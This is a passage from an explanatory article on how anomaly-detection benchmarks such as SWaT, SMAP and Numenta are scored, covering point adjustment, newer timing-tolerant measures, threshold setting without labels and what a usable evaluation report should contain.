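| SWaT, water treatment | 0.216 | 0.969 | 0.935 |
| WADI, water distribution | 0.109 | 0.965 | 0.855 |
| MSL, Curiosity rover | 0.190 | 0.931 | 0.927 |
| SMAP, satellite | 0.227 | 0.961 | 0.942 |
| SMD, servers | 0.080 | 0.804 | 0.944 |

Random scores beat every published detector on four of the five datasets. The exception was the server data, where faults last only 90 readings on average. This shows that an adjusted F1 score of 0.9 is no evidence of skill. The published detectors weren't necessarily useless, since most had much higher unadjusted F1 scores than random scores did on several datasets.

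Kim and colleagues also compared the detectors with two simple alternatives, an untrained network and an anomaly score equal to the size of the input. Without point adjustment, GDN beat both alternatives on four of the five datasets, and each of the other six detectors beat both on at most one. Much of the apparent progress in these years may therefore have come from point adjustment.

*Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports point-adjusted scores next to the ordinary F1 score, while acknowledging that the adjusted scores can overestimate performance. On one dataset, *CRAFTIIF* has an F1 score of 0.641 with point adjustment, but without it, no threshold could have given a score above 0.527.

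### The measures that replaced it

Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter version called PA%K, which counts the whole fault as detected only if more than K% of its readings raise an alarm. In the example, the random detector flags about 1% of the fault, so a K of 20 would leave its low score unchanged. Other researchers count the fault as detected only if the first alarm comes within a set number of readings after the fault begins. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite F-score when one warning per fault is enough. This score combines recall per fault with precision per reading, so the random detector would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 5% and a score of 0.10.

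Two other families of measures tolerate small timing errors. Affiliation measures give alarms credit for being close to a fault. Volume-under-surface (VUS) measures extend the area under a curve by also varying how much timing error they tolerate. VUS-ROC extends AUROC, and VUS-PR extends the area under the precision-recall curve.

In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether detectors with no skill can still score well on the new measures. In the main test, Lyu used 250 time series with one anomaly each and counted how often a random detector reached 90% of the best score from six real detectors. The table shows the results for one random run and for the best of 41.

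| Measure | One random run | Best of 41 random runs |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% of series | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 60% |
| AUROC | 4% | 60% |
| PA%K, with K at 20 | 1% | 7% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 8% |

The new measures are therefore an improvement if researchers report a single run. If they repeat an experiment and publish the best result, affiliation and AUROC-type measures can again give random detectors high scores. When a series has only one anomaly, a random detector's AUROC varies widely around 0.5, so the best of many runs will be high. A measure based on precision stays near the base rate, because random alarms are almost all false when anomalies are rare. Even so, on the Numenta benchmark's data, the best VUS-PR from 41 random runs came close to that of the real detectors on a quarter of the series.

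The affiliation metric also barely penalizes bad timing. In Lyu's tests, alarms that were off by four times the length of the anomaly still scored nearly full marks. If a fault lasts an hour, an alarm four hours away would look like a success to the researcher, even though the crew would experience it as a false alarm.

Most of these measures also ignore how many separate false alarms occur. According to *DQE* (2026), many give the same score to one long false alarm as to several short ones with the same total length, although the short ones would interrupt a crew more often. The European spacecraft benchmark avoids this by counting false alarms as events.

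A detector can score well on a measure that accounts for timing and still raise many false alarms. Dhyani and Mukherjea tried several changes to an autoencoder for IBM's cloud service. One change raised its Numenta score from 17 to 41, the highest in their study, but also raised the number of normal readings flagged as anomalies from 250 to 3,318, or from 1% to 13% of the total. They rejected this version as impractical, but a reader who saw only the scores would have chosen it.

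### What happens without test labels

*Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*, published in February 2026, trained four deep detectors and one older method on the first 70% of each recording and tested them on the rest. It set the thresholds using only data from the training period. That data included fault labels, so an operator without any labels would have even less information for setting them.

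It used a version of the Numenta score in which a perfect detector gets 100 and one that never raises an alarm gets 0. A negative score means that the detector was worse than having none, by the benchmark's weights. Each score in the table is for one detector on one group of recordings.

| Data | Negative scores | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exathlon, computing jobs with injected faults | 17 of 50 | −8,292 | 98 |
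| Microsoft cloud services | 0 of 45 | 0 | 63 |
| Numenta data streams | 7 of 35 | −13 | 20 |
| IBM cloud service | 3 of 15 | −14 | 0 |

With the standard Numenta weights, a score of −8,292 corresponds to roughly 1,500 false alarms for every real anomaly. That score came from a group of Exathlon recordings in which normal data drifted away from the training data. All four deep detectors scored below −3,000 on these recordings, while the older method, isolation forest, scored 47. Isolation forest measures how easily random splits can separate a reading from the others, and gradual drift affected it less. It did worse than most of the deep detectors on the Microsoft data, so it isn't a general solution.

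A score of 0 can mean different things. Some groups of recordings contained nothing to detect, so raising no alarms was correct. The IBM data contained real incidents, but no detector did better than one that never raises an alarm. Dhyani and Mukherjea's best detector scored 29 on data from the same service, but they picked the threshold from a curve that required labelled incidents. Their models and alarm rules also differed, so the choice of threshold may explain only part of the gap.

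The loss was much smaller in a controlled setting. In *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing*, Zanon Diaz, Siogkas and Corcoran (2025) trained an autoencoder on photographs of flawless seals on sterile packaging for medical devices, from a production line where lighting and position barely vary. They compared a threshold chosen for the highest accuracy on labelled images with one set two standard deviations above the mean score of normal images.

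| Threshold | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 1 seal in 1,000 is defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With fault labels | 0.938 | 0.922 | 6% | 1.5% |
| From normal images only | 0.847 | 0.983 | 18% | 0.6% |

The last two columns are calculated from the study's figures, which imply that about half of the test images showed defects. Without fault labels, the detector missed far fewer defects but rejected three times as many good seals. If the scores had followed a bell curve and new images had scored like the calibration images, the threshold would have flagged only 2.3% of good seals.

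Zanon Diaz and colleagues conclude that a threshold set from normal data is reliable enough for the early use of such a system. In their test set, this lower threshold caught one more defect for every two extra false alarms, which seems to support the conclusion. If only 1 seal in 1,000 is defective, though, there would be about 1,900 extra false alarms for each additional defect caught. That could still be worthwhile for a sterile implant if a second inspection is cheap, but a factory couldn't throw away every flagged seal. Here, the high share of defects in the test set understates false alarms more than the use of fault labels does. Even with labels, the published precision of 94% would fall to 1.5% at this defect rate.

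A second way of scoring the same images caught every defect, whether or not the threshold was set using fault labels. But it also rejected 56% of good seals with the labels and 68% without them, so perfect recall did not show that the detector was useful.

### What a usable report contains

A usable report gives the threshold, the data used to set it, and the false positive rate and recall at that threshold. Deng recommends keeping these figures separate from ranking measures such as AUROC. If researchers also publish a best-threshold score, they should state that finding the threshold required test labels.

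A usable report also gives the number of false alarms per day. In Dhyani and Mukherjea's test, which covered about 92 days, their best detector, TimesNet, raised 110 false alarms, or about 1.2 a day. About one alarm in 20 was real. An operator can judge from these figures whether the detector is worth having, but can't judge that from its Numenta score of 29. Because false alarms cluster, the report should give the number for the worst day or week as well as the average.

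Detection delay needs its own measure, because an alarm in the last minute of a ten-hour fault counts as a full success under point adjustment and in recall per fault, even though the machine may have failed hours earlier. Wagner and colleagues note that most measures don't account well for delay. The most useful measure is the share of faults detected in time to act. Median delay alone isn't enough, because it leaves out faults the detector missed.

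Recall is very uncertain when a test contains few faults. TimesNet detected 6 of the 18 incidents, a recall of 33%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 59%. The improved autoencoder in the same study detected 5, too small a difference to tell which would detect more incidents in future. Repeating the training with different random starting points doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the 18 incidents stay the same. Researchers who repeat it should report all the runs or, as Lyu recommends, at least disclose how many there were.

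Papers should also report recall separately for each type of fault. Detector B's overall recall of 84% could mean that it catches every worn bearing and no blocked inlets. This could happen if the test set contains many worn bearings and few blocked inlets, even if blocked inlets are more common or more dangerous in the plant. The tile experiment shows how much a result can depend on which fault types were available when someone chose the threshold.

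Researchers often inject faults because real ones are rare. The SWaT data contain 41 attacks that researchers carried out on a small water-treatment plant, and Exathlon contains six types of injected fault. Researchers know exactly when an injected fault starts, so they can easily measure detection delay, and they can inject enough faults of each type to narrow the confidence intervals. But according to the cloud-telemetry benchmark, Exathlon's injected faults have regularities that real cloud data lack.

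The experimenter also chooses how severe the injected faults are, which can determine the measured recall. Suppose scores on normal data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold allows a false positive rate of 0.1%. If injected faults raise the average score to 5, the detector catches 97% of them. If they raise it only to 3, it catches 46%. A report should therefore give recall at several severities and list injected and real faults separately. Even then, the results for injected faults apply only to the kinds of fault the experimenter thought to inject.
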